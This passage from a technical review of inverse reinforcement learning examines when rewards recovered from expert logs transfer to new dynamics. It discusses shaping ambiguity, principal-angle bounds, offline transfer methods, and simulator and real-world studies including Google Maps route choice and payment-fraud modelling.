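Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on their 2023 result about full-dimensional sets of dynamics, meaning sets that contain some environment and every sufficiently small change to its transition probabilities. A reward transfers exactly to all the dynamics in such a set if and only if the analyst knows it up to a constant. The investment example doesn't contradict this result, because changing the size of the productivity shocks changes the dynamics in only one of many possible ways.

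Exact transfer is a strict standard, because a reward can fail it by an amount that hardly matters. Suppose that each action in the two-state example does the opposite of what it used to with probability q. The true preference for R is then 0.9(1 − 2q), while a stored reward gives 0.9(1 − 2q(1 − c)). With q = 0.01 and c = 1, the agent picks R 71.1% of the time instead of the correct 70.7%.

Approximation can also hurt transfer. With finite logs, a learner finds only a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where such a reward has the wrong sign. The example again has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the expert acts at random and any state-only reward fits. In the second, the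 next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition, but a small β can make it hard to detect a recovered reward that is the exact opposite of the truth, such as −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. With β = 0.01, the second expert picks the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time. Under the reversed reward, that probability would be 49.8%. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 50,000 visits to state 0.

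In a third environment, state 1 is permanent, and an agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1. With the true reward, the agent moves with probability 79% at each step. With the reversed one, it moves with probability 4%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of 4.81, and the best possible total, with entropy included, is about 16.2. (Their printed formula for this environment has state 1 where the reported loss requires state 0.)

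### Principal angles

The rank condition determines only whether two families of rewards meet at a single point, ignoring constants. With approximate data, each family becomes a band, because rewards close to the family also fit the log reasonably well. The reward must lie where the bands overlap. This overlap is small if the bands cross at a steep angle, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin and can include rewards far from the true one.

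The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, and principal angles measure how steeply two of these subspaces cross. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle left after removing that shared direction, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. For the original and swapped two-state environments, θ₂ is about 84°. If the actions are swapped only 1% of the time, it is about 0.6°.

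Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward is within ε of optimal under the true one, whatever the new dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

Here η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the discount factor and the range of the rewards. Reducing the angle from 84° to 0.6° makes the guarantee about 18,000 times weaker.

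The constants are too large for the bound to certify that a given reward is safe to reuse. For the fully swapped pair, with rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives an ε about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as large as ε̂. Most of this comes from a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Tsallis entropy, a different entropy bonus, avoids the exponential factor and gives about 4 × 10¹², which is still far too large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and point out that the result covers the worst case. The bound is more useful for comparing possible pairs of environments.

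With a single expert, they prove a local guarantee:

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }

D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More expert data reduces the first term but not the second. The second term comes from shaping and shrinks only if the new dynamics are closer to the old ones. The example with q = 0.01 was a favourable case, where even c = 1 did little harm.

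### Matching an expert from a different environment

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which dynamics the expert faced. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that does not know them. The learner sees only the share of time the expert spends in each state, and seeks the maximum-entropy policy that matches those shares in its own environment. The reward depends only on the state. Viano and colleagues justify this by arguing that the quality of an action depends on the dynamics, so a reward for actions should not transfer. This argument works when an action matters only for its effects, as with pressing a button, but fails when the expert cares about the action itself, as with a driver who dislikes hard left turns in any city.

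They compare this learner with one who receives the same kind of data from an expert in the learner's own environment. The true returns of the two policies differ by at most

γR_max/(1 − γ)² · max ‖P_learner(·|s,a) − P_expert(·|s,a)‖₁

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and the maximum is over state-action pairs. At γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor is 90. If the learner's actions do the opposite of the expert's 1% of the time, the distance is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8, when returns can range from 0 to 10. The same bound applies to an offline learner who matches the expert inside an estimated model. At γ = 0.99, keeping the gap below 1 in a possible range of 100 would require an estimated model whose probabilities are off by at most 0.0001 in total at every pair.

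In the fully swapped environment, the distance is 2 and the bound is 180, but the actual gap is zero because a learner that must match the expert's time in state 1 can do so by pressing L instead of R. Distance between dynamics therefore predicts difficulty poorly when the learner matches states instead of actions.

Sometimes no policy can match the expert. If the expert always reaches state 1 but the learner's actions work only 75% of the time, the learner can't spend enough time there. Viano and colleagues propose a rank test for whether a match exists. As they state it, the test only checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and it allows negative probabilities. This example passes the test with a solution in which the learner chooses action R with a "probability" of 1.5.

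They propose training the policy against an opponent who takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. This makes the policy robust to a range of dynamics, but it does not improve the estimate of the expert's reward.

### Transfer between two fixed logs

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study a fully offline case. The learner has an expert log from a source environment and a reward-free log, collected under any behaviour, from a target environment. The two environments share a reward but can differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature. They select the reward using an anchor, in the broad sense of a known average reward under a reference policy μ.

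The modular approach uses the two logs in turn. It first estimates the anchored reward by solving the same equation as GenPQR for the value of following μ in the source environment, then treats that reward as known and solves the soft Bellman equation for the target. The coupled approach solves both equations together. A candidate solution's residual is the amount by which it fails to satisfy an equation, and the learner looks for a pair of value functions whose residuals a class of test functions cannot detect.

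The modular and coupled approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, so the comparison concerns only how errors spread. Hao and colleagues separate three main contributions to the error in the target values. Errors in the estimated source transitions and in the estimated target transitions affect both methods. The third contribution, the source residual left by imperfect fitting, enters the modular estimate directly but cancels to first order in the coupled one.

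A small example shows where the cancellation comes from. Suppose the anchor action always returns to the same state, where it contributes −1 to the source value at each step, and γ is 0.9. The correct value is −10, but fitting stops at −9.8. The modular method subtracts this value to get the reward of every other action in that state, so those rewards are 0.2 too low. The residual is −1 + 0.9 × (−9.8) + 9.8 = −0.02, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives −0.2, which is the correction needed to move the fitted value from −9.8 to −10. Solving the two equations jointly applies this correction to the target equation without a separate step.

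The coupled method has two disadvantages. It has to search over source and target functions together, so Hao and colleagues do not claim that it outperforms the modular method in every finite sample. It also needs the target data before it can start, whereas the modular method produces a reward that an analyst can reuse in any number of new environments.

#### What the logs must cover

The guarantees depend on several coverage ratios. These are like the ratio Zhao and colleagues use for RLP, but they use the worst case over state-action pairs instead of the average.

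- The target log must cover the pairs that the best target policy visits.
- The expert log must cover the pairs that the reference policy μ visits in the source environment.
- For the coupled method, the expert log must also cover the pairs that the best target policy visits in the target environment.
- For the modular method, the expert log must cover everything that appears in the target log, and the target log must satisfy a further coverage condition along the path from the true target values to the estimated ones.

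The requirements on the expert log are the hardest to meet, because transfer is most useful when the new dynamics send the agent to new states. If the best target policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the expert log, the coupled method's ratio is at least 100.

Under these conditions, if the classes of candidate functions are finite and contain the true ones, the squared error in the target values shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the size of each log. The bound on the final policy's loss is proportional to the unsquared error, so it shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from each environment. The main analysis assumes the expert's action probabilities are known, but an extension covers the case where the learner must estimate them.

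No amount of data corrects a wrong anchor, such as the one that gives c = 1 in the two-state example. Hao and colleagues say explicitly that they study what happens after someone has chosen a reward from the family.

### Pooling experts who want different things

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coverage problem by using many agents at once. The agents share an environment but have different rewards, like commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. To predict how each commuter would react to a closed train line, a planner needs to know their preferences about routes that many of them have never used.

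Tran and colleagues assume that the agents' choices share a low-rank structure. They arrange the log-odds of each action against a reference action in a matrix, with one row per agent and one column per state and action, and assume that its rank is at most a small number k. Suppose k is 1, and two drivers' log-odds for the same turn downtown are 1.0 and 0.5. If the first driver's log-odds for a turn near the airport are 0.8, the second driver's must be 0.4, even if the second has never been there.

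This works only if the agents who visit a state differ in the relevant ways. With k = 2, one dimension might represent the value of speed and the other the value of money. If only people who care about speed use a station, we can't infer from their choices there what a thrifty commuter would do. The coverage condition of Tran and colleagues rules this out by requiring a constant, c₀, to be above zero. This constant is the smallest share of an estimation error's squared size that falls on agents and states in the log, weighted by how often they appear, across all errors compatible with the low-rank structure.

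If the true rank is at most k and the learner knows the source dynamics, the error in the log-odds shrinks roughly like √(k/n)/c₀, where n is the total number of records. The loss of each agent's new policy shrinks at the same rate, multiplied by a factor that depends on where the policy goes in the target environment. This is faster than the n^(−1/4) rate of Hao and colleagues, but it requires stronger assumptions: the target dynamics must be known, since the planner specifies them, and there must be finitely many states and actions. The bound also covers the total error across all agents, so it gives relatively little information about any one of them.

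Tran and colleagues pool agents with different rewards in one environment. This improves coverage but does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping, because c remains free for every agent. They therefore rely on an anchor that must hold for all agents at once. For example, if the anchor is that staying at home is worth zero, it must be worth zero to every commuter. Rolland and colleagues instead combine experts with the same reward in different environments, which helps to determine c.

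The low-rank structure also saves computation, because the learner can convert k basic patterns into rewards and combine them instead of solving a separate problem for each agent. To keep this saving, the experiments omit a term that makes each agent's action probabilities add up to one. The theorem covers only the exact version, which includes the term. Omitting the term is algebraically equivalent, up to shaping, to adding a bonus of −log π̂(a₀|s) to each agent's reward, where a₀ is the reference action, so agents appear to like states where they rarely take that action. Tran and colleagues found that this had a mild effect or none on reward recovery in their tests.

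### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the analyst can ask for more demonstrations, they can also choose the angle between environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a list of available dynamics. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one and the expert provides m trajectories under it. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

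The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. The learner measures how informative an environment is by the curvature of the best achievable soft value with respect to θ. High curvature in some direction means changing the reward in that direction changes the expert's behaviour a lot, so the learner needs few demonstrations to estimate the reward in that direction. If the curvature is zero, as it always is in shaping directions, no number of demonstrations is enough. In the two-state example, a decision in the fully swapped environment carries about 10,000 times as much information about c as one in an environment where the actions swap only 1% of the time.

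The algorithm has two phases:

1. Go through the available dynamics in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. Then repeatedly pick the environment whose information is largest relative to what the learner has already collected, and refit the reward after each round.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss of the resulting policy, in the worst of the available environments, is at most of order

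d_* d_U / (nm)

up to logarithms, provided that the first phase takes no more than half the rounds and m is not too large. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the available dynamics can identify between them, and d_* is a related measure of dimension that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Their bound for going through the environments in turn throughout has the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee when there are many environments and most are redundant. With 100 environments and 10 identifiable directions, its bound is 10 times lower.

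Halving this bound takes only twice as many demonstrations. The rate is fast because performance is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the policy's performance only in proportion to the square of that error. However, it may take a long time to reach the region where this rate applies. The first phase requires an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the task's length, and the number of rounds needed to gather it depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues therefore set the length of the first phase by hand in their experiments, and they consider the theoretical requirement conservative.

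For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This term depends on how much the new environment relies on reward directions that none of the listed dynamics identify. For example, if every environment on the list used the original two-state actions, c would stay undetermined and the recovered reward would not be guaranteed to transfer to the swapped environment.

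### Which results apply to fixed logs

| Result | Expert data | What the learner must know about the dynamics | Compatible with fixed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolland and colleagues | Logs of one reward in two or more environments | Old and new dynamics, at least approximately | Yes, if the logs exist |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The same for universal transfer; one log for local transfer | Old dynamics, to check the angle and the fit | The theorems are; their algorithm also runs policies in each old environment |
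| Viano and colleagues | The expert's time in each state | The learner's own environment | Yes, if those dynamics are known |
| Hao and colleagues | One log, plus an anchor | A reward-free log from the new environment | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | Logs of many agents in one environment, plus an anchor | The new dynamics, exactly | Yes |
| Villin and colleagues | New demonstrations in chosen environments | All the available dynamics | No |

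Villin and colleagues also describe a version that selects all the environments in advance, for when querying the expert repeatedly is impractical, but it still needs new demonstrations. An analyst with old logs could use the same information measure to decide which to combine, although the guarantee would not cover that use.

A second log may already exist if the environment changed during recording. Rolland and colleagues suggest using a single expert who adapts to changing conditions, which they consider common in economics and finance. A hospital whose equipment changed halfway through its records might qualify, but the analyst has to assume that the physicians kept the same priorities and understood the new equipment. Suppose that in the two-state example the expert stops caring about the task just as the actions swap, and chooses at random from then on. A reward with c = 0.5 fits both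 logs perfectly, so the analyst would conclude that the expert had always given half weight to state 1 and half to moving right.

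## Experiments that reuse a recovered reward

Papers use the word "transfer" for different experiments. Some train a new policy in the environment where the expert acted, while others change the dynamics first. Only the second kind can reveal harm from shaping terms in the recovered reward, because these terms don't alter the optimal policy while the dynamics stay the same.

### New training under the old dynamics

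The least demanding test trains a new policy on the recovered reward in the original simulator. Yue and colleagues did this with CLARE's reward, which they had learned from logs, and Park seems to have tested BiCQL-ML in the same way. The new agent may find an odd way of moving forward that the recovered reward overvalues, and because the reward is no longer updated, nothing corrects the error. A high return under the true reward therefore suggests that extrapolation errors were small wherever the agent went.

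A low return is harder to interpret for CLARE because its reward is designed to be conservative, which an agent in the real simulator doesn't need. The return may be low because CLARE inferred the expert's reward incorrectly, or only because the reward was too conservative.

Zeng and colleagues tested a recovered reward on a different dataset with the same dynamics. They learned the reward using medium-expert data, used it to label the transitions in a medium-replay log, and trained a policy offline on the labelled log. The medium-replay log includes mistakes made by a robot that is still learning, so the reward has to score behaviour unlike the expert's. They present the experiment as evidence that their method recovers a high-quality reward. But the survival instinct described earlier could also produce a good policy here, so the experiment needs the same control, with every label set to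 zero.

### Changing the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine reported the best-known experiments with new dynamics in their 2018 paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They learned one reward in a maze and reused it after altering the maze. They learned another from a simulated four-legged robot and reused it after disabling some of the robot's legs. These are natural tests because the robot's goal stays the same even though it has to walk differently.

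These experiments provide little evidence about recovering rewards from fixed logs, because the method ran its current policy in the original environment throughout training and could correct the reward in response.

#### Sepsis treatment with two logs

The experiment by Hao and colleagues comes closest to the situation of a hospital that has only records. They used a sepsis treatment simulator with four clinical variables and three treatments, each either given or not, and simplified it to 128 states and 8 actions. To create the target environment, they altered how patients' conditions change but kept the same set of possible outcomes. They also changed the discount factor and the temperature.

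The target log had 25,000 episodes of 20 decisions each. The expert log had between 2,500 and 12,500 episodes. Even the smallest expert log averaged about 49 decisions per state-action pair, compared with nearly 490 in the target log. The anchor fixed the reward for giving no treatment.

The experiment compares the modular estimator, which recovers the reward before planning, with the coupled estimator, which does both together. A third method, Coupled-Offset, starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction. The table shows results for the smallest expert log, averaged over ten draws of the data and ten optimisation seeds. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. Value error is the squared error in the estimated value of a state, averaged equally over all states. The source expert's temperature is 1, so an agent with a temperature of 0.05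 is 20 times as sensitive to differences in value as the source expert.

| Target temperature | Regret: modular | Regret: Coupled-Offset | Regret: coupled | Value error: modular | Value error: Coupled-Offset | Value error: coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0571 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0547 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

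The coupled estimator cut the value error by about 90% but regret by only 1% to 4%, because all three methods chose about equally good actions. At a temperature of 0.05, differences between the learned policy and the best one contributed only about 0.016 to each method's value error. Most of the modular method's error came from errors in estimating the value of its chosen actions. A hospital that only wants a treatment rule would therefore gain little from coupling, but one that also wants to predict how well the rule will perform could gain a lot.

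A more accurate reward did not always come with a better policy. At the same temperature, the squared error in the reward was 5.6 for the modular method, 4.8 for the coupled method and 18.6 for Coupled-Offset, yet the coupled method and Coupled-Offset had the same regret. Hao and colleagues trace this to the anchor. The method computes each action's reward by comparison with no treatment, so an error in the source value of no treatment affects the recovered reward of every other action in that state. The average squared error in that value was 489 for Coupled-Offset and 122 for the coupled method. When they weighted each state-action pair by its share of the expert log, the two methods' source values were about equally accurate, so the large errors must be on pairs that are rare in the log.

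The experiment compares three ways of transferring a reward but doesn't include a policy that copies the source expert, so it doesn't show how much transfer improves on imitation. It also measures errors against the reward that satisfies the anchor, so it doesn't test what happens when the anchor is wrong.

#### Recommendations with a favourite topic removed

Tran and colleagues tested their low-rank method in RecSim, which simulates a recommendation service. At each step, a user sees ten items on four topics and either clicks one or skips them all. The state records how many times the user has clicked on each topic, which gives 6,561 states. Each topic has a limit of between five and eight clicks, after which the user loses all interest in it for the rest of the episode. Four of the eight users like a single topic, and the other four have evenly mixed tastes. All eight plan ahead and choose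 by softmax, exactly as in the maximum-entropy model.

After learning each user's reward from fixed logs, Tran and colleagues made that user's favourite topic rarer in the recommendations. This pushed users into states they had seldom visited. The new dynamics were known, so they could compute the best policy for each learned reward exactly. They scored each policy by its return under the true reward, as a share of the best possible return.

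The low-rank method was compared with behaviour cloning, with a method that clusters users, and with versions of GenPQR and IQ-Learn fitted to each user separately or to all users together. When the recommendations were unchanged, cloning and IQ-Learn were competitive with the low-rank method. As the favourite topic became rarer, cloning fell behind, and the low-rank method had the highest returns across the range of changes.

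For every additional 10% of its time that a policy spent in states absent from that user's log, its return, measured as a percentage of the best possible return, fell by 17.1 points with IQ-Learn and 17.6 with GenPQR. With the low-rank method it rose by 2.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.2 to 8.3, so there may have been no effect.

Tran and colleagues measured the correlation between estimated and true rewards in states that a user never visited but other users did. In RecSim, the low-rank method's correlation was 0.40 with 100 decisions per user and 0.72 with 10,000. The clustering method's correlations were 0.13 and 0.34 for the same amounts of data, even with the best number of clusters. In a driving simulator with 100 decisions per driver, the low-rank method's correlation was 0.88, while GenPQR fitted to each driver separately had a correlation of about −0.1.

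To test whether coverage caused these differences, they deleted records from the users who provided the most information about one dimension of preference in certain states. For comparison, they deleted the same number of records without targeting those users. The targeted deletions increased the error more, mainly in the targeted dimension. This supports the condition in their theorem that the users who visit a state must differ in the relevant ways.

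The transfer test was not run in the driving simulator or the third environment, a grid of four rooms. Ordinary trajectories in those two already covered the features that determine the reward, so plausible changes to the dynamics did not take agents beyond their logs as clearly as in RecSim. Planning there would also have required neural networks, whose errors would have been hard to separate from errors in the reward. These are good reasons to study coverage in RecSim. But the large gap between methods was therefore measured in an environment chosen because coverage fails there, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

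The setup favoured the low-rank method in other ways. The simulated rewards were built from four features, and the method assumed a rank of four. When Tran and colleagues varied the assumed rank, accuracy fell gradually as the rank became too low. They also adjusted the true rewards to satisfy the anchor before computing the correlations, so these do not test whether an anchor would be right for real users.

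### Learning from more than one environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested whether a larger principal angle between two experts' environments makes the recovered reward transfer better. They used a 6 × 6 grid with four moves and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent one extra square. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Raising the probability of a push from 0.01 to 1 made the two environments more different and increased the angle. They then planned with the recovered reward in two new environments, one with a constant south wind and one with no wind but the effects of the four moves rotated.

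In both cases, the policy's loss under the true reward shrank as the angle between the original environments grew, and the effect was stronger with the rotated moves. When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on its random starting values, as the theory predicts for nearly parallel families of rewards.

The method needed a lot of data. Each expert provided between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps, so even the smallest log averaged about 700 decisions for each of the 144 state-action pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the need for data to overfitting, because their reward can take a separate value for every pair. The learner was also not offline, since it sampled 100 new trajectories from each of the two environments at each of its 30,000 updates, about six million in total.

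Villin and colleagues' main method is not offline, because the learner chooses where the expert demonstrates, but their baselines are relevant to fixed logs. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method ten to learn from, with 100 expert trajectories in total. They then measured each method's largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments, averaged over 20 runs. For reward-learning methods, they planned a new policy in each unseen environment, using that environment's known dynamics.

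The table shows the losses, multiplied by 100, for two types of training set. In a uniformly diverse set, a reward learned in any of the ten environments transfers poorly to each of the others. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some pairs of environments are similar and others are very different.

| Method | Where the expert demonstrates | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
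| Active choice with a warm-up | Each in turn, then chosen by the learner | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen by an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, which learns one robust policy | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
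| GAIL, an adversarial imitation method | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The round-robin schedule doesn't depend on what the learner finds out, so its 100 trajectories could have come from old logs. In the uniformly diverse sets, it did nearly as well as active choice and cut the loss from learning the reward in one environment to about a sixth. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it cut the loss by only a fifth, because many of its demonstrations came from environments that added little information. An analyst with ten old logs would therefore want to check how much their environments differ before expecting much from combining them.

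More surprisingly, learning a reward in one environment did worse than cloning the expert there, in both types of set, by many times the standard errors. When the training environments were equivalent, all the methods did about equally well, so the problem lies in what one environment leaves undetermined about the reward. The measure may also contribute, because it records the worst result across 1,000 environments, and planning with a partly wrong reward does the most damage where the dynamics make its errors matter.

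RIME's results point to the same cause. RIME imitates experts from several environments with a single policy, without learning a reward, but in the uniformly diverse sets its loss was about a quarter of the loss from learning a reward in one environment. In this experiment, the variety of demonstrations mattered more than learning a reward.

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with the same rewards at three goals but different walls. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 trajectories to match the performance of round-robin with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. If the rest of such a maze is open, a maximum-entropy expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it. Failed or aborted attempts in an old log might be informative for the same reason, provided the analyst knows what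 was blocked.

### How much of the evidence comes from fixed logs

Every experiment here used a simulator with a true reward for checking. They differ in what the learner had to work with.

| Study | What changed before reuse | Reward learned only from fixed logs | How the new policy was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | By acting in the simulator |
| Zeng and colleagues | The log used for training | Yes | From a log |
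| Fu, Luo and Levine | A maze; a robot's legs | No | By acting in the simulator |
| Hao and colleagues | Dynamics, discount factor and temperature | Yes | From a log |
| Tran and colleagues | Supply of the favourite topic | Yes | With known dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Wind; effects of the moves | No | With known dynamics |
| Villin and colleagues | Transition probabilities; maze walls | No, except that some baselines could use fixed logs | With known dynamics |

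Only Hao and colleagues and Tran and colleagues designed experiments to learn a reward from fixed logs and reuse it under new dynamics, and only the sepsis study also learned the new dynamics from a log. This evidence is thin and mixed. In the sepsis simulator, where the set of possible outcomes stayed the same, even the simple modular method produced policies about as good as those from the coupled methods. In the recommender, established methods lost much of their return once users left the states in their own logs. The one-environment baseline of Villin and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because it did worse than cloning even with known dynamics.

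These environments all have a finite number of states, at most 6,561. The simulated robots behind most offline benchmark scores have continuous states, and methods are tested on the same robot that produced the logs. A direct test of reuse would be to learn a reward from the standard benchmark logs of an intact four-legged robot, freeze that reward, disable some of the robot's legs as in the 2018 experiments, and train again. Cloning and a reward of zero would be useful baselines, and an agent trained on the true reward would show how well the disabled robot can do.

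## Studies on records of real decisions

With real records, researchers have no true reward to compare with the recovered one, so they have to check it indirectly. Some of these checks are much stronger than others.

The strongest test of a recovered reward is to fit it on decisions made before a real change in conditions, such as a new toll, and then predict what people do afterward. Shaping terms that were harmless before the change can now cause wrong predictions, so the test can reveal that a reward is wrong. The second strongest is a live trial, which shows whether something built from the reward is useful, though other parts of the system may be responsible for the result. Predicting held-out choices under the old conditions is weaker still. It can expose a restricted reward that doesn't fit, but log π(a|s) predicts those choices as well as the true reward does. The weakest test is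 whether the estimates look plausible, since researchers rarely say in advance which estimates they would reject.

The strongest check is hard to carry out because reward recovery is most useful where there is no comparable past case. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose very high taxes on new cars have hardly varied. Gillingham and co-authors (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under those taxes and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody can test that forecast directly unless Denmark changes its taxes.

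The best-known real record in this field is Rust's 1987 data on when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. Kang and colleagues call the problem the standard framework for evaluating estimators in economics, but they use a simulated version with known costs. Success on simulated data shows that an estimator works when the model is right, not that the real manager decided by mileage alone. If he also listened for engine noise, some of his replacements would look random in a log of mileages.

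### Route choice in Google Maps

The largest of these studies is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Its log covers two weeks of trips in the app's navigation mode, split by date into training and evaluation sets. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, which left 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation.

The table shows results for car trips in nine cities. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. The last column is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the driver's actual choices a higher probability.

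| Model | Routes matched exactly | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2% | 4.44 |
| Maximum entropy, neural network | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| Maximum entropy, separate reward for each link in the map | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| Maximum entropy, neural network plus link rewards | 50.1% | 2.89 |

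Learning weights for general features raised accuracy 2.5 percentage points above the hand-tuned model's, while the best maximum-entropy model raised it 7.4 points. Most of the gain therefore required rewards for particular links, which don't carry over to roads elsewhere. The original taxi study avoided such rewards for that reason. When Barnes and colleagues tested models trained in one region on another, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, although regional differences in how the map represents roads could have the same effect.

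The two measures also rank the rewards differently. Link rewards alone matched more routes than the neural network did, but gave drivers' actual choices a far lower likelihood. A study's choice of measure could therefore determine which reward it judges better.

For the worldwide model, the researchers used a variant that considers all possible routes for a limited number of steps and assumes the best route after that. It matched 49.6% of routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned model. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, thinking through the next few turns and approximating the rest. The evidence is slight, since in the nine cities the variant beat the best maximum-entropy model by only 0.2 points (p = 0.051).

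Shaping causes fewer problems here than in most applications. If there is no discounting and each move between road segments has its own reward, shaping adds the same amount to every route from A to B, even when a road closes. The recovered reward can still be wrong if drivers know things the map doesn't record.

### How a missing fact becomes a preference

In one of the study's examples, the map marked a road in Nottingham as private property because it had a gate, so the model started with a large penalty for using it. But the gate is never closed, and drivers went through it, so the fitted model gave that road a large positive reward.

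Suppose that the direct route through the gate is better than the detour by 3 units of reward, that the map wrongly subtracts 10 for private property, and that 95% of drivers take the direct route. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, so the link reward b must satisfy

3 − 10 + b = 2.94

which gives b = 9.94. The bonus cancels the map's error almost exactly, and the model predicts routes well. But anyone who read the bonus as a preference would conclude that people in Nottingham love driving through gates.

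The opposite error occurred in Spokane. The map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward for that link, as if drivers disliked the road. If the city removed the posts, drivers could start using the road, but the stored reward would still steer routes away from it.

Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane example, and a similar one in Syracuse, by looking at the links with the largest learned rewards in each region. They treat such cases as an advantage, because the rewards show where the map is wrong. They acknowledge that, even after careful data cleaning, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

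Two other gaps are harder to spot. The model used travel times estimated from historical traffic, so a driver who left the main road because of a jam that day may seem to dislike the main road. All the trips were also recorded in navigation mode, so the app was guiding the drivers whose preferences the researchers wanted to learn. If 60% of drivers accept the app's suggestion without thinking and the rest split evenly between two equally good routes, 80% take the suggested one. The model would infer that the suggested route has a reward 1.39 higher than the other's, and an app that used the inferred reward would keep suggesting it.

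### What payment fraudsters seem to want

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats fraudsters as the experts. It uses records from the payment company Ant International, covering 26 million payments by 1.29 million users. The expert log consists of payment sequences that ended in a payment labelled fraudulent. The state is the user's history of payments and their outcomes, and an action sets the card, device, amount, waiting time and other details of the next payment.

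The reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features combine an outcome with a response, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after the platform rejects a payment as risky. He and colleagues learn the weights by matching the average features of real sequences with those of sequences generated by the current policy, as in the taxi study. The policy's actions depend on whether each generated payment would go through, so they simulate the outcomes with a model adapted from the company's risk-control system.

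They then used the policy to generate synthetic fraud and added it to the training data of fraud detectors. On the company's main detector, the share of fraud found among the riskiest 2% of payments rose by 1.62 percentage points. Several comparisons help to explain this gain:

- Repeating real fraud examples instead of generating new ones raised the share by 1.09 points.
- Synthetic fraud from a cloned policy, with the same network design and the same way of proposing payments, lowered it by 0.36 points.
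- Removing the combined outcome-and-response features from the reward, but not from the policy's inputs, cut the gain to 0.65 points.

The last comparison is the most informative about the reward because it changes the reward but not the policy's design. It suggests that the learned preferences helped. The synthetic data did not improve results for every detector, however. With XGBoost, it lowered the share by 0.05 points, while repeating real examples raised it by 0.33.

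A 30-day live test compared two production detectors with and without the synthetic data. The share of fraud found rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented US$9,738 in losses. This is good evidence that the synthetic data helped, but the live test did not include detectors trained on repeated real examples. In the offline tests, repeating real examples had produced about two thirds of the gain on the main detector.

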